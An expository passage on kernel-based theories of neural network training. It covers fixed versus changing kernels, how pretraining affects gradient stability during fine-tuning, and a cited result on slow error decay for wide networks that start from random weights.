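The strongest reason to keep the fixed-kernel account is that theories of changing kernels build on it. They use the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's components along its eigenvectors to measure how well the kernel suits the target. The account also gives quantitative predictions before training, such as how long a network needs to learn a given frequency. Since the kernel changes more slowly after the first few passes, one can treat the rest of training as kernel gradient flow with the kernel reached by then. That kernel already depends on the labels, however, so the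 df of this later phase leaves out the complexity that came from choosing the kernel.

Fine-tuning may be closer to the fixed-kernel case than training from scratch. When Jeffares and colleagues pretrained their residual network on photographs of house numbers, the gradients of its hidden and output layers changed less and settled sooner during later training on CIFAR-10 than without pretraining. The gradients of its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, changed more.

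*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) argues that a large change in the kernel does not necessarily improve generalisation. It uses the target's alignment with the leading eigenfunctions to explain why networks generalise better on some tasks than on others.

The fixed-kernel account predicts failures that practitioners do not see. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Chen, Li and Lin for very wide, fully connected networks that start from ordinary random weights. In the fixed-kernel regime, the best error these networks can reach falls only as n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target is, because training is slow to remove the error left by the random starting function. With d = 10 input coordinates, halving the error would take about 20 times as much data. Making the starting function exactly zero avoids the problem in theory, but networks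 in ordinary use start from random weights and still learn well from high-dimensional data.
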